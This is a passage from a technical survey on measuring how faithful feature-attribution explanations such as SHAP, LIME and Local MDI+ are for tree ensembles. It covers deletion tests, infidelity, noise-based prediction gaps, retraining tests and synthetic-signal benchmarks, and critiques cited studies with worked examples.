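Deletion tests replace features with a neutral value, usually the average over the dataset. Let $S_k$ be the $k$ features that an explanation ranks highest. Write $x^{\setminus S}$ for the case with the features in $S$ replaced, and $x^{S}$ for the case with all the other features replaced. Sarpong and Commey describe two measures that go back to DeYoung and colleagues:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x^{\setminus S_k}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x^{S_k}).$$

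Here $f$ is the probability that the model assigns to its predicted class. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the top features lowers this probability sharply, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those features preserves it.

These measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose an ensemble returns 0.6 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is 1, plus 0.3 if $x_3$ is 1. The input being explained is $(1,1,1)$, and the evaluator deletes a feature by setting it to 0.

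| Top feature in the explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0.3 |
| $x_3$ | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Deleting $x_1$ doesn't change the prediction because $x_2$ has the same effect, so the explanation that includes $x_3$ scores better on comprehensiveness. The one that includes $x_1$ scores better on sufficiency because $x_1$ alone preserves more of the prediction. Redundant features like $x_1$ and $x_2$ are common in random forests.

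Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of the measures comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that this happens because each measure checks a different claim, not because of measurement error. Comprehensiveness checks whether the prediction depends on certain features, sufficiency checks whether those features are enough to support it, and infidelity checks whether the output changes by the amounts the attribution implies. In their view, evaluators have to justify their choice of measure by how people will use the explanation.

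The replacement value matters especially for trees, because a tree's output depends only on which side of each threshold a value falls. For example, suppose a tree has one split at 0 and outputs 0 below it and 1 above it. For a case at $-0.1$, replacing the feature's value with its average changes the output by 1 if the average is 0.05, but has no effect if the average is $-0.05$.

Yes/no features have the same problem. If 20% of patients smoke, the average is 0.2, and a tree that splits at 0.5 sends that value down the same branch as a non-smoker's 0. Deletion can therefore change the model's output only for smokers. For the other 80% of patients, ranking smoking first does not improve an explanation's score, even if the model relies heavily on smoking.

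Comprehensiveness also depends on $k$, the number of deleted features. When $k$ equals the total number of features $d$, all explanations get the same comprehensiveness because the evaluator deletes every feature. Evaluators therefore often average comprehensiveness over several values of $k$, which gives the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

### Infidelity

Deletion tests use only the order of the features. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also uses the size of the scores. The evaluator subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the case and compares the change that the attribution predicts with the change that occurs:

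$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^\top \phi - [f(x) - f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

A lower score is better. The formula treats each $\phi_j$ as a slope, the change in output per unit of the feature. Shapley values and path value scores are contributions to the output, so an evaluator has to convert them to slopes by dividing each one by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing explanations only with others of the same kind.

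The attribution with the lowest infidelity depends on the perturbations. Consider the AND function at $(1,1)$, where setting one or both inputs to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. If the evaluator changes one input at a time, the attribution $(1,1)$ has zero infidelity. If the evaluator always changes both, any pair of scores that sums to 1 has zero infidelity. If all three changes are equally likely, $(2/3, 2/3)$ has the lowest infidelity.

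Yeh and colleagues prove more general versions of this. If the perturbations are tiny changes to single features, the best attribution is the gradient. A tree ensemble's gradient is zero everywhere except at its thresholds, so an all-zero explanation would be best for almost every case. If the evaluator sets random groups of features to zero, with probabilities taken from the Shapley formula, the best attribution gives the Shapley values. KernelSHAP fits a regression that uses these probabilities as weights, so it should do well on that version of the test.

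Shanklin and colleagues found a similar match in a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for telling applicants why they were denied credit. The procedure names the factors with the largest Shapley values. Among notices of the same length, these factors also maximize a perturbation measure, which is the correlation, again with Shapley weights, between how far the score falls and the share of named factors the evaluator has replaced. An auditor who used this measure would always rate the procedure's notices highest.

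Infidelity is also sensitive to scale. For $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$, lowering both features by 1 lowers the output by 3. An attribution of $(6, 3)$ has the right ranking and proportions but predicts a fall of 9. Its squared error is 36, while an attribution of $(0, 0)$ has a squared error of 9.

### Adding noise

The benchmark *OpenXAI* (2022) adds random noise to features instead of replacing them. Its prediction gap for a set of features $S$ is

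$$\text{PG}(x,S) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(x') - f(x)\bigr|, \qquad x'_j = x_j + \delta_j \ \text{ for } j \in S,$$

where each $\delta_j$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) averages this over the top feature, the top two, and so on, and higher is better. A companion measure, PGU, perturbs the unimportant features, and lower is better. Evaluators usually standardize the features first, so that the same $\sigma$ is comparable across them.

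In the one-split tree, the output of a case at $-0.1$ changes only if the noise exceeds 0.1. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the probability of this is $1 - \Phi(0.1/0.3) = 0.37$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Since the output can only change by 1, the expected squared gap is also 0.37. For a case at $-0.6$, the expected squared gap is $1 - \Phi(2) = 0.02$.

Both cases follow the same path to the same leaf, so all their path scores and marginal Shapley values are identical. The gap differs because it measures how near a case is to a threshold, on a scale that the evaluator picks. The gap is useful for checking whether a small measurement error could change the prediction, but less useful for explaining why a case got a lower output than the average case.

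The choice of $\sigma$ can also reverse a ranking. Add a second tree that outputs 3 when $x_2$ is above 0 and 0 otherwise, and explain the case $(-0.1, -0.6)$. If half of the data lies above each threshold and the features are independent, path value and Shapley values both give $x_1$ a score of $-0.5$ and $x_2$ a score of $-1.5$. These are the expected squared gaps:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Perturbing $x_1$ | Perturbing $x_2$ |
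|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.46 | 2.47 |

According to this test, an explainer that returned exact Shapley values would rank the features in the wrong order with $\sigma = 0.3$ and in the correct order with $\sigma = 1$. The order reverses at a $\sigma$ of about 0.35.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) makes a similar objection with a model that outputs 1 whenever $x_1$ is positive and ignores $x_2$. For the case $(2,2)$, perturbing $x_2$ never changes the output, so an explanation that ranks $x_2$ first should score worse than one that ranks $x_1$ first. But with $\sigma = 0.3$, the case is more than six standard deviations from the threshold, so perturbing $x_1$ almost never changes the output either. The gap between the two explanations' scores is only 0.02 with $\sigma = 1$ and 0.16 with $\sigma = 2$. The paper points out that tuning $\sigma$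 until the right explanation scores better requires knowing in advance which explanation is right.

### Computing the squared gap exactly

Evaluators normally estimate PGI by drawing many random perturbations. Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Estimation of Feature Importance Faithfulness for Tree Models*, show that tree ensembles allow an exact calculation if the evaluator squares the change in output instead of taking its absolute value:

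$$\text{PG}^2(x,S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x') - f(x))^2\bigr].$$

Simply averaging the signed changes would not work, because increases and decreases could cancel. Squaring avoids this but gives large changes more weight.

For every leaf $v$ in the ensemble, let $y_v$ be its output and let $X_v$ be 1 if the perturbed case lands in it and 0 otherwise. The ensemble's output is then $f(x') = \sum_v X_v y_v$. With $c = f(x)$, expanding the square gives

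$$\text{PG}^2(x,S) = c^2 - 2c\sum_v y_v \Pr[X_v = 1] + \sum_{u,v} y_u y_v \Pr[X_u = 1,\, X_v = 1].$$

What remains is to find the probability that the perturbed case lands in both $u$ and $v$. Each split on the way to a leaf restricts one feature to values above or below a threshold, so a case reaches the leaf exactly when every feature on the path lies in a certain interval. To land in both leaves, each feature $q$ must lie in the overlap of its two intervals. Call this overlap $[l_q, r_q)$. The noise is independent across features, so the probabilities multiply:

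$$\Pr[X_u = 1,\, X_v = 1] = \prod_{q \notin S} \mathbf{1}\bigl[x_q \in [l_q, r_q)\bigr] \prod_{q \in S} \bigl[F_q(r_q - x_q) - F_q(l_q - x_q)\bigr].$$

$F_q$ is the distribution function of the noise on feature $q$, and $q$ runs over the features on either path. If one leaf requires a feature to be at least 0 and another requires it to be below 0.5, a case at $-0.1$ with $\sigma = 0.3$ reaches both with probability $\Phi(2) - \Phi(0.33) = 0.35$. If the intervals don't overlap, the probability is zero, as it always is for two different leaves of the same tree. (The printed pseudocode leaves out this check, and without it the difference can be negative.)

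In the ensemble with two one-split trees, the current output is $c = 0$ and only the leaves with outputs 1 and 3 matter. With $\sigma = 0.3$ and both features perturbed, the squared gap is

$$1 \times 0.369 + 9 \times 0.023 + 2 \times 3 \times 0.369 \times 0.023 = 0.62.$$

Calculating each pair of leaves from scratch would take time proportional to $n^2 D$ for $n$ nodes and trees of depth $D$. But moving from a node to its child changes the interval of only one feature, so the algorithm by Gajewski and colleagues updates one factor of the product instead of recalculating all of them. This reduces the time to $O(n^2)$ for one set of features. Squared PGI for a ranking of $d$ features takes $O(n^2 d)$ time.

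The table compares the exact algorithm with sampling on three datasets, about wine quality, California house prices and Parkinson's disease. It shows the average error of sampling, relative to the average exact value, when sampling runs for about as long as the exact algorithm. Quasi-random sampling spreads its points more evenly than ordinary random sampling.

| Model | Random samples in the same time | Error, random | Error, quasi-random |
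|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 100 to 500 | 6% to 16% | 1% to 9% |
| Up to 40 boosted trees | 4,000 to 20,000 | 0.8% to 1.9% | 0.1% to 0.4% |

The advantage of the exact algorithm shrinks as the model grows, because its running time grows with the square of the number of nodes, $n$, while the time per sample grows at most linearly. Forty trees of depth 4 have up to 1,240 nodes, so $n^2$ is about 1.5 million. For 500 trees with 64 leaves each, it is about 4 billion. Sampling is probably adequate for large ensembles, especially since an error of 1% is small compared with the effect of choosing a different $\sigma$.

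### A ranking built for the test

Gajewski and colleagues also used the squared gap to explain predictions. Their greedy method first picks the feature with the largest squared gap. It then adds the feature that gives the largest gap when combined with the first, and so on. They compared the resulting rankings with those from path-dependent TreeSHAP.

The rankings differed considerably. For the boosted models, the two methods agreed on the most important feature in only 13% to 57% of cases, depending on the dataset and $\sigma$. On the wine data, which has 11 features, agreement was as low as 13%, compared with 9% for picking features at random. Agreement increased with $\sigma$.

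When the test used the same $\sigma = 0.3$ as the greedy method, the greedy rankings scored 14% higher than SHAP on the housing data, 53% higher on the wine data and 87% higher on the Parkinson's data. This is weak evidence about which rankings are more faithful, since the greedy method tries to maximize the quantity that the test measures. Gajewski and colleagues call the result not very surprising. Tests with a different noise level are more informative, and in them the advantage can disappear. Greedy rankings built with $\sigma = 0.1$ scored lower than SHAP on the wine and housing data when the test used $\sigma = 1$.

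They therefore added two tests that the greedy method does not directly optimize. Both measure prediction error after removing the top one to three features. In the first, they replaced these features with random draws from the data and averaged the predictions. Greedy rankings with a small $\sigma$ did better than SHAP on the housing data, and there was no significant difference on the other two datasets. In the second, they trained new models without the features, and SHAP did better.

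### Training a new model without the features

Remove-and-retrain, which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids replacement values entirely. The evaluator trains a new model without the top features and checks how much accuracy falls. For local explanations, each case can have different top features, so Gajewski and colleagues trained a separate XGBoost model for every subset they might need. If $m_{-S}$ is the model trained without the features in $S$, and $S_k(x)$ contains the top $k$ features for case $x$, the measure is

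$$\text{RMSE}_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(m_{-S_k(x_i)}(x_i) - y_i\bigr)^2}.$$

A higher score is better, because removing important features should worsen the model's performance. Testing every combination of up to three removed features requires $11 + 55 + 165 = 231$ models for the wine data, which has 11 features, and 833 for the Parkinson's data, which has 17.

Each retrained model receives inputs like the ones it trained on, but it is no longer the model that the explanation describes. Suppose $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ and the original model uses only $x_1$. A model trained without $x_1$ can predict just as well from $x_2$, so a correct explanation that names $x_1$ scores the same as one that names an irrelevant feature. Shanklin and colleagues leave retraining out of their framework because it changes the model instead of testing a fixed one.

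Retraining is useful for people who want to know which measurements they could stop collecting. SHAP's better result on this test means that its top features carried more information about the outcome that the remaining features could not replace. The greedy rankings could still be better at finding the features that the original model is most sensitive to near the case.

### Inputs unlike the training data

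Testing the original model has its own drawback, because the altered cases may not resemble anything in the training data. Many datasets encode a category such as region as several yes/no columns, exactly one of which is 1 in each case. Replacing that 1 with the column's average can produce a case that a tree treats as belonging to no region.

Changing a feature value can move a case to a leaf that few training rows reach, and that leaf's output can determine the result, as with marginal Shapley values. In the two equivalent trees from earlier, making $x_2$ negative for a case with both features positive raises the output by only 0.03, because the altered case reaches a rare leaf that returns 2.03. If that leaf returned 1, the same change would lower the output by 1, and $x_2$ would look far more important.

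An explanation that correctly predicts how the model responds to unrealistic altered cases is faithful to the model, but it may mislead users who care only about realistic ones. Smaller noise keeps the altered cases closer to the data, but the changes then cross only the nearest thresholds.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* proposes AXE, a measure that evaluates explanations on the original data, without altering inputs. It uses nearest-neighbour models to check whether the features that an explanation ranks highly separate the explained model's predictions. However, AXE can't distinguish a feature that the explained model uses from an unused copy of it, since both separate the predictions equally well.

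### The remaining results for LambdaMART

In their study of ranking explanations, Rahnama and colleagues used four perturbation-style measures in addition to the path frequency score. Two are deletion tests, which they call validity and completeness. (Elsewhere, completeness often means that the scores sum to the prediction minus a baseline. Sarpong and Commey note that additive methods pass a test of that property trivially.)

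Their text defines validity as the change in the predicted score after removing important features, yet they treat small values as good. The labels on their plot make more sense. There, validity measures the change after removing unimportant features, which should be small, and completeness measures the change after removing important ones. They replaced 10% to 50% of the features with averages and calculated the area under the resulting curve. The table shows the best explanation on each measure, with the random baseline's score in brackets.

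| Measure | MQ2008 | Web10K | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity (lower is better) | LPI 11.07 (119.29) | LPI 0.07 (109.22) | LPI 0 (62.95) |
| Completeness (higher is better) | KernelSHAP 261.62 (124.45) | LPI 333.84 (106.78) | LIME 186.65 (61.87) |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | EXS (R) 2.96 (7.76) | LIRME 0.11 (0.83) | EXS (R) 2.11 (7.37) |
| "Fidelity" (study reads higher as better) | Random 8.66 | LIRME 1.30 (1.25) | Random 8.54 |

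LPI did best on validity for all three datasets, but it has an advantage because it scores features in nearly the same way as the test does. It also benefits from giving unused features a score of zero. If the Yahoo model doesn't use at least half of its 699 features, removing the half of the features that LPI ranks lowest cannot change any prediction, which would explain the perfect score.

In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage on 32 datasets, using random forests, XGBoost and logistic regression. Their Feature Ablation method replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in the model's output. On a measure that correlates attributions with the changes from perturbing features, Feature Ablation's average scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.99 across groups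 of models with similar accuracy, compared with 0.21 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP and $-0.10$ to 0.50 for LIME. Pereira and colleagues attribute Feature Ablation's scores partly to the fact that the method and the measure both perturb features. On a deletion test that removed features in order of importance, the three methods' averages differed by at most about 0.04 within each group.

LIME and KernelSHAP also used only 200 samples per explanation in that benchmark, where the datasets had 93 features on average, so their low scores may be partly due to this setting.

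The infidelity results for LambdaMART are harder to trust. Rahnama and colleagues describe replacing the top 20% of features with their averages and multiplying the attribution by the altered document. The original formula multiplies the attribution by the *difference* between the unaltered and altered documents. Suppose the model is $f(x) = 2x$, the case is at 3 and the average is 0. The correct slope of 2 has zero error under the original formula. Under the altered formula, the same slope predicts a change of $2 \times 0 = 0$, but the true change is 6.

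EXS (R) had the best infidelity score on MQ2008 even though its completeness, 127.02, was barely above the random baseline. It seems unlikely that an explanation could predict the effects of changing features so well while hardly identifying the important features.

Surprisingly, random explanations ranked first on "fidelity" for two datasets, MQ2008 and Yahoo. Rahnama and colleagues define this measure as the mean squared error between the prediction $f(d)$ and the product $d \cdot \phi$ of the document and its attribution, but they treat larger values as better. If smaller errors are treated as better, random explanations rank last on both datasets, as one would expect. EXS (R) then ranks first on both, and LPI ranks first on Web10K.

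Even with the direction corrected, the measure suits only some explainers. It multiplies each score by the feature's value, which makes sense for a slope but not for a Shapley value. With the same model $f(x) = 2x$, a case at 3 and an average of 0, the correct Shapley value is 6, but the measure multiplies it by 3 to get 18, which gives a squared error of $(18 - 6)^2 = 144$.

### An audit with a flat score

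Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited explanations for models that predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar. The dataset has 83 features but only 253 records. They replaced the top $k$ features with averages and calculated

$$F_k(x) = 1 - \frac{|f(x) - f(x^{\setminus S_k})|}{|f(x)| + \epsilon},$$

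where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. These are the averages over 30 test cases:

| Model and explainer | 3 features | 10 features | 41 features | 82 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.858 | 0.792 | 0.762 | 0.757 |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.875 | 0.811 | 0.775 | 0.757 |

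Ralinirina and colleagues use a formula that gives 1 when removing the top features doesn't change the prediction, but they interpret a value near 1 as a sign that the prediction shifts noticeably. Half of their overall Trust Score comes from this measure, which raises the score of explanations whose top features have less effect.

They blame XGBoost's flat scores on overconfidence and conclude that the measure can no longer separate good explanations from bad ones. But if overconfidence kept the prediction from moving, the score would be near 1. The actual score of 0.62 means that the prediction moved by 38% on average, and replacing only three features caused almost all of that movement. XGBoost may have relied on very few features, and both explainers may have found them, which would be a good result. Replacing three random features instead would help to check this. If the score stayed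 near 1, the explainers' choices would have mattered.

### Many ensembles with similar accuracy

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, ran perturbation tests on many models. A Rashomon set contains all the models whose error is close to the best model's, here within 15%. They started with 85 models from six families, including linear models and neural networks, but only tree ensembles qualified for the sets. The set for California house prices contained 16 boosted models, and the set for wine quality contained 11 boosted models and 16 random forests or closely related extra-trees models.

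They shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount and compared the change in output with the SHAP and LIME scores, using 50 test cases per dataset:

| Test | Housing: SHAP | Housing: LIME | Wine: SHAP | Wine: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature moves the output less than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Spearman correlation of scores with changes in output | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
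| Effects of the top two features are out of proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Random attributions had a correlation of about 0, so the attributions from both explainers contain information about sensitivity. But shifting features with scores near zero still changed the prediction or the explanation by more than the allowed tolerance 26% to 33% of the time.

The frequent failures of proportionality are weaker evidence against the explainers, because the effect of a fixed shift, like that of noise, depends on how far each feature value is from the trees' thresholds. In the ensemble with two one-split trees, the Shapley values for $(-0.1, -0.6)$ are $-0.5$ and $-1.5$. Raising $x_1$ by 0.3 changes the output by 1, but raising $x_2$ by 0.3 doesn't change it, which violates proportionality. With a shift of 0.7, the changes are 1 and 3, which have the same ratio as the Shapley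 values. Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the size of the shift and that a violation doesn't necessarily mean the explainer has failed.

SHAP gave different top features for 10% to 12% of the pairs of models. If these differences reflected the models, each model should have been more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. This was not true for 66% to 76% of those pairs, about the same rate as with random attributions. LIME almost always gave the same top feature for every model in the wine set. One feature may dominate in all 27 ensembles, or LIME's linear approximations may hide differences between them.

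## Testing on data or models whose important features are known

LIME almost always ranks the same feature first on the wine data, but this result is hard to judge because nobody knows which features the wine models should rely on. An evaluator can reduce that uncertainty by generating outcomes from chosen features, or by explaining a model simple enough that its own terms can serve as the reference.

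### Generating outcomes from chosen features

In a synthetic signal test, the evaluator picks a set $A$ of signal features, generates each outcome as $y = g(x_A) + \text{noise}$, and trains a tree ensemble on all $d$ features. The explanations should rank the signal features above the others. The usual score is the AUC, with the signal features as the positives instead of the top $K$ features, and ties counted as half.

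The ensemble is trained without $A$, on a limited number of noisy rows. Suppose that five independent signal features contribute equally and together account for 10% of the variance in the outcome, and that there are 76 noise features and 300 training rows. Each signal feature then has a true correlation of 0.14 with the outcome. The strongest sample correlation between a noise feature and the outcome will typically be about 0.15 by chance. A forest trained on these rows will probably split on that noise feature, and an explanation that correctly reports this will lose points for it.

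This is why Rahnama raises the blame problem for synthetic tests. More data helps, since with 10,000 rows the largest chance correlation of any noise feature would be only about 0.026. But when features are correlated, even an accurate forest may rely on features other than those in $g$.

Many generators also treat the same features as important in every case. Rahnama describes an exception called Switch, a dataset in which one feature decides whether features 2 to 5 or features 6 to 9 set the outcome. When features 2 to 5 set the outcome, features 6 to 9 should get zero. A marginal Shapley value would still give them some credit, because the model might have used them if the switch were unknown. An evaluator who writes case-by-case labels therefore has to decide the disputed question of whether features that matter only in other branches should get credit.

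### Local MDI+

Liang and colleagues designed Local MDI+ to find the signal features for single cases. It builds on the result that a tree is a least-squares regression on variables made from its splits. For each tree, it works in four steps:

1. Turn every split $s$ into its regression variable $\psi_s$.
2. For every feature that the tree splits on, add the feature's raw value as another variable.
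3. Fit a linear model to the actual outcomes, using all the training rows, including the out-of-bag rows that the tree did not train on. The main experiments use an elastic net, whose penalty shrinks coefficients and sets some to zero.
4. For each case, add up the terms that belong to each feature.

The score of feature $j$ in one tree is

$$\phi^{+}_j(x) = \sum_{s \text{ splits on } j}\hat\beta_s\,\psi_s(x) + \hat\gamma_j\,x_j,$$

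or zero if the tree never splits on $j$. The ensemble's score is the average over its trees.

Removing the raw values, the penalty and the out-of-bag rows would make these scores identical to the path value scores, as Agarwal and colleagues point out for the underlying regression.

### Recovering the signal

For their synthetic tests, Liang and colleagues took the features from 12 real datasets, which kept the natural correlations, and generated only the outcomes. They used three rules: a sum of five features, a sum of five features plus five products of pairs, and

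$$\sum_{m=1}^{5}\Bigl(X_{2m-1} + \mathbf{1}[X_{2m-1}>0]\,\mathbf{1}[X_{2m}>0]\Bigr).$$

The signal accounted for 10% to 80% of the variance in the regression tests. In the classification tests, up to 15% of the labels were flipped. Sample sizes ranged from 300 to 1,000.

Local MDI+ had a higher average AUC than LIME, TreeSHAP and the path impurity score under the first and third rules. For the rule with products of features, Liang and colleagues describe its regression results only as competitive, with an advantage when the signal was weak. This pattern makes sense because all three rules contain linear terms, which Local MDI+ adds to the trees in its second step. A rule built only from thresholds would be a harder test of the method.

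The signal labels are also the same for every case, so a fixed list of the true signal features would get a perfect AUC of 1, while an explanation that adapted to each case could do worse. Under the third rule, changing $X_2$ alone has no effect when $X_1$ is negative. If each feature is equally likely to be positive or negative, an average of 2.5 of the ten signal features have no effect on a given case when changed alone. An explanation that gave zero to these features and to all the noise features would have an average AUC of $(7.5 + 2.5 \times 0.5)/10 = 0.875$.

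### Strongly correlated features

Liang and colleagues also repeated the simulation by Agarwal and colleagues for single cases, with 250 samples and 100 features. Fifty of the features were correlated, and six of those determined the outcome. Liang and colleagues varied the correlation from 0.5 to 0.99 and kept the signal at 10% of the variance.

When the correlation was strong, LIME, TreeSHAP and the path impurity score all ranked the independent noise features above the signal features. Local MDI+ ranked the signal features highest at every level of correlation, on average over 50 runs.

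This result is useful for finding the real signal. But the trees in this simulation split more often on the independent noise as the correlation rises, so the other explainers' attributions may be accurate for the forest. An evaluator could check this by shuffling each group of columns and measuring how much the forest's predictions change.

A correlation of 0.99 between features also limits what any method can find. The part of a signal feature that the other 49 correlated features do not share has a correlation of less than 0.01 with the outcome, while the sampling error of a correlation is about 0.06 with 250 samples. So Local MDI+ can reliably separate the correlated group from the independent noise, but it should hardly be able to tell the six signal features from the 44 near-copies.

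### Retraining on the top features

For real outcomes, whose true signal is unknown, Liang and colleagues used a version of remove-and-retrain. In each training row, they kept the features ranked highest by that row's explanation and replaced the rest with averages. They trained a new forest on the altered rows and measured its accuracy on unaltered test rows. With the top 10% of features kept, the average ranks over 12 datasets were 1.25 for Local MDI+, 2.17 for LIME, 2.83 for TreeSHAP and 3.75 for the path impurity score. For gradient-boosted trees, where the path impurity score was not available, the average ranks were 1.08 for Local MDI+, 2.33 for LIME and 2.58 for TreeSHAP.

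These comparisons used at most 2,000 rows per dataset because LIME is slow. A second experiment left LIME out and used the full datasets. These are the $R^2$ values for two of them:

| Dataset | Features kept | Local MDI+ | TreeSHAP | Path impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave Energy | 10% | 0.72 | −0.19 | −0.96 |
| Wave Energy | 30% | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Super Conductivity | 10% | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
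| Super Conductivity | 30% | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

A negative $R^2$ means the new forest predicted worse than always predicting the average outcome. Choosing uninformative features would not normally lower $R^2$ this much, since a forest with nothing to learn from would predict close to the average. Keeping more features also lowered the accuracy of Local MDI+ on the Super Conductivity data, from 0.83 to 0.76.

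A likely cause is the mismatch between training and test rows. If an explainer ranks wave height highly for only half of the training rows, the other half contain the average height instead, and the new forest learns to associate that artificial value with those rows' outcomes. The test rows all contain real heights, so the forest wrongly applies this association to heights close to the average. An explainer that picks the same features for every row avoids this problem because every column is then either intact or constant, and a forest cannot split on a constant column.

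The test therefore favours explanations that vary little between cases, which is odd for a test of local attributions. Local MDI+ may benefit, because its raw-value term can give a feature credit even if the case's path never tests it. The right control would be to use the same global ranking for every case. If that did as well as Local MDI+, the test would show that Local MDI+ finds features that are predictive overall, but not that it finds the right ones for each case.

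Liang and colleagues also tested simpler variants of their method. The simplest leaves out the raw values, the penalty and the out-of-bag rows, so by the regression result it should equal the path value score, though they do not call it that. They ranked each variant against LIME, TreeSHAP and the path impurity score. "Stability" here means how consistently a method picks the same top features for a case across five forests with different random seeds.

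| Variant | Retraining rank, 10% kept | Retraining rank, 20% kept | Stability rank, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split variables only | 2.50 | 2.00 | 3.08 |
| With out-of-bag rows | 1.67 | 1.83 | 2.75 |
| With raw values as well | 1.67 | 1.17 | 1.33 |
| Full Local MDI+ | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

The simplest variant was about average among the four methods. Most of the gain in stability came from the raw values, the part of Local MDI+ that has no counterpart in the trees.

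### Does a refitted model still explain the forest?

Local MDI+ scores are terms of a new model fitted using the forest's splits, and this model can differ from the original. Suppose the outcome equals $x$, which is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a tree splits once at 0, predicting −0.5 below and 0.5 above. Refitting on the split and the raw value of $x$, without a penalty, gives $x$ a coefficient of 1 and the split a coefficient of 0. Cases at 0.1 and 0.9 then get scores of 0.1 and 0.9, although the tree predicts 0.5 for both. The path value score is also 0.5 for both.

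The refitted model in this example is better because it predicts the outcomes perfectly. Refitting also tends to improve predictions on real data. Agarwal and colleagues found that their refitted ensemble, RF+, had a higher test $R^2$ than the random forest on 23 of 24 regression tasks. On the 18 tasks where the forest's $R^2$ exceeded 0.1, the average improvement was 4.4%. This improvement means that RF+ and the forest make different predictions.

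Agarwal and colleagues say they want scores from the global version of the method to reflect the population, "rather than merely being a description of an algorithmic model". Such scores suit a biologist, but not a loan applicant who needs to know why the original forest rejected their application.

Refitting to the tree's predictions instead of the labels would remove both the conflict and the method's advantage. The split variables already reproduce a tree's predictions exactly, so an unpenalized regression would give the raw values no weight and return the path value scores. The method therefore recovers signal better because it departs from the forest. If a bank or hospital used RF+ to make its predictions, the scores would be a more natural explanation of that model.

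The stability results need the same caution. All five forests in that experiment learned from the same outcomes, and Local MDI+ fits its coefficients to those outcomes again for each forest, so we should expect similar scores even where the forests differ. A faithful explainer should give different scores when two forests rely on different features.

Liang and colleagues also report two practical uses. In the first, they looked for a counterfactual for each test case by choosing, from the training rows with a different predicted class, the one with the most similar attributions. Local MDI+ found rows closer to the original case than the other explainers did, with an average distance of 7.6 on one housing dataset, compared with 9.5 for both LIME and TreeSHAP. But searching directly for the row closest to the original case with a different predicted class would always do at least as well, and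 it requires no attributions. In the second, they grouped Miami houses by their attributions and fitted a separate linear regression to each group. Groups based on Local MDI+ reduced the error by 40% compared with a single regression. Like the clustering of Alzheimer's patients by Shapley values, this shows that the scores are useful for finding subgroups, but it doesn't show that they describe the forest.

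### Linear models as the reference

Rahnama and colleagues tested explainers on transparent models instead. Across 40 datasets, their reference was weight times feature value, $w_j x_j$, for both linear and logistic regression. (The tiny logistic regression from the first section, which they label AND, actually fits OR. Its average probability over the four inputs is 0.75, the share of ones in OR. So its output of 0.75 for the case $(1,0)$ was not an error.)

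Shapley values subtract the feature's average before multiplying by the weight, which gives $w_j(x_j - \mu_j)$. Suppose a linear model adds 1,000 to a house's price for each later year of construction. For a house built in 1990, weight times value gives the year a credit of 1,990,000. If the data record the house's age in 2020 instead, the model makes the same predictions with a weight of −1,000, but the credit becomes −30,000. If the average house dates from 1980, the Shapley value is 10,000 either way. Like weight times value, the raw-value term in Local MDI+, as defined, is sensitive to where a feature's zero lies.

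Rahnama and colleagues largely avoid this mismatch for numerical features by standardizing them to have an average of zero. But each category becomes its own yes/no column, whose average isn't zero. Suppose four regions are equally common and have weights of 0.2, 2, −2 and 1. For a case in the first region, the reference is 0.2 for that region and 0 for the other three, while the Shapley values are 0.15, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.25. By absolute size, the first region ranks first in the reference but last among the Shapley values.

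The reference for categories can also be arbitrary. Adding 1 to all four region weights and subtracting 1 from the intercept leaves every real prediction unchanged, because each case belongs to exactly one region, but it raises the reference for the first region from 0.2 to 1.2. If the evaluator treats region as one feature, subtracting the average gives a score of −0.1 with either set of weights, which is a good argument for doing so.

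Rahnama and colleagues found these average Spearman correlations with their reference. The split of the logistic regression results by dataset type is calculated from their figures.

| Model and datasets | LIME | KernelSHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 20 datasets | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Logistic regression, 6 datasets with only numerical features | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression, 14 datasets with categorical features | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

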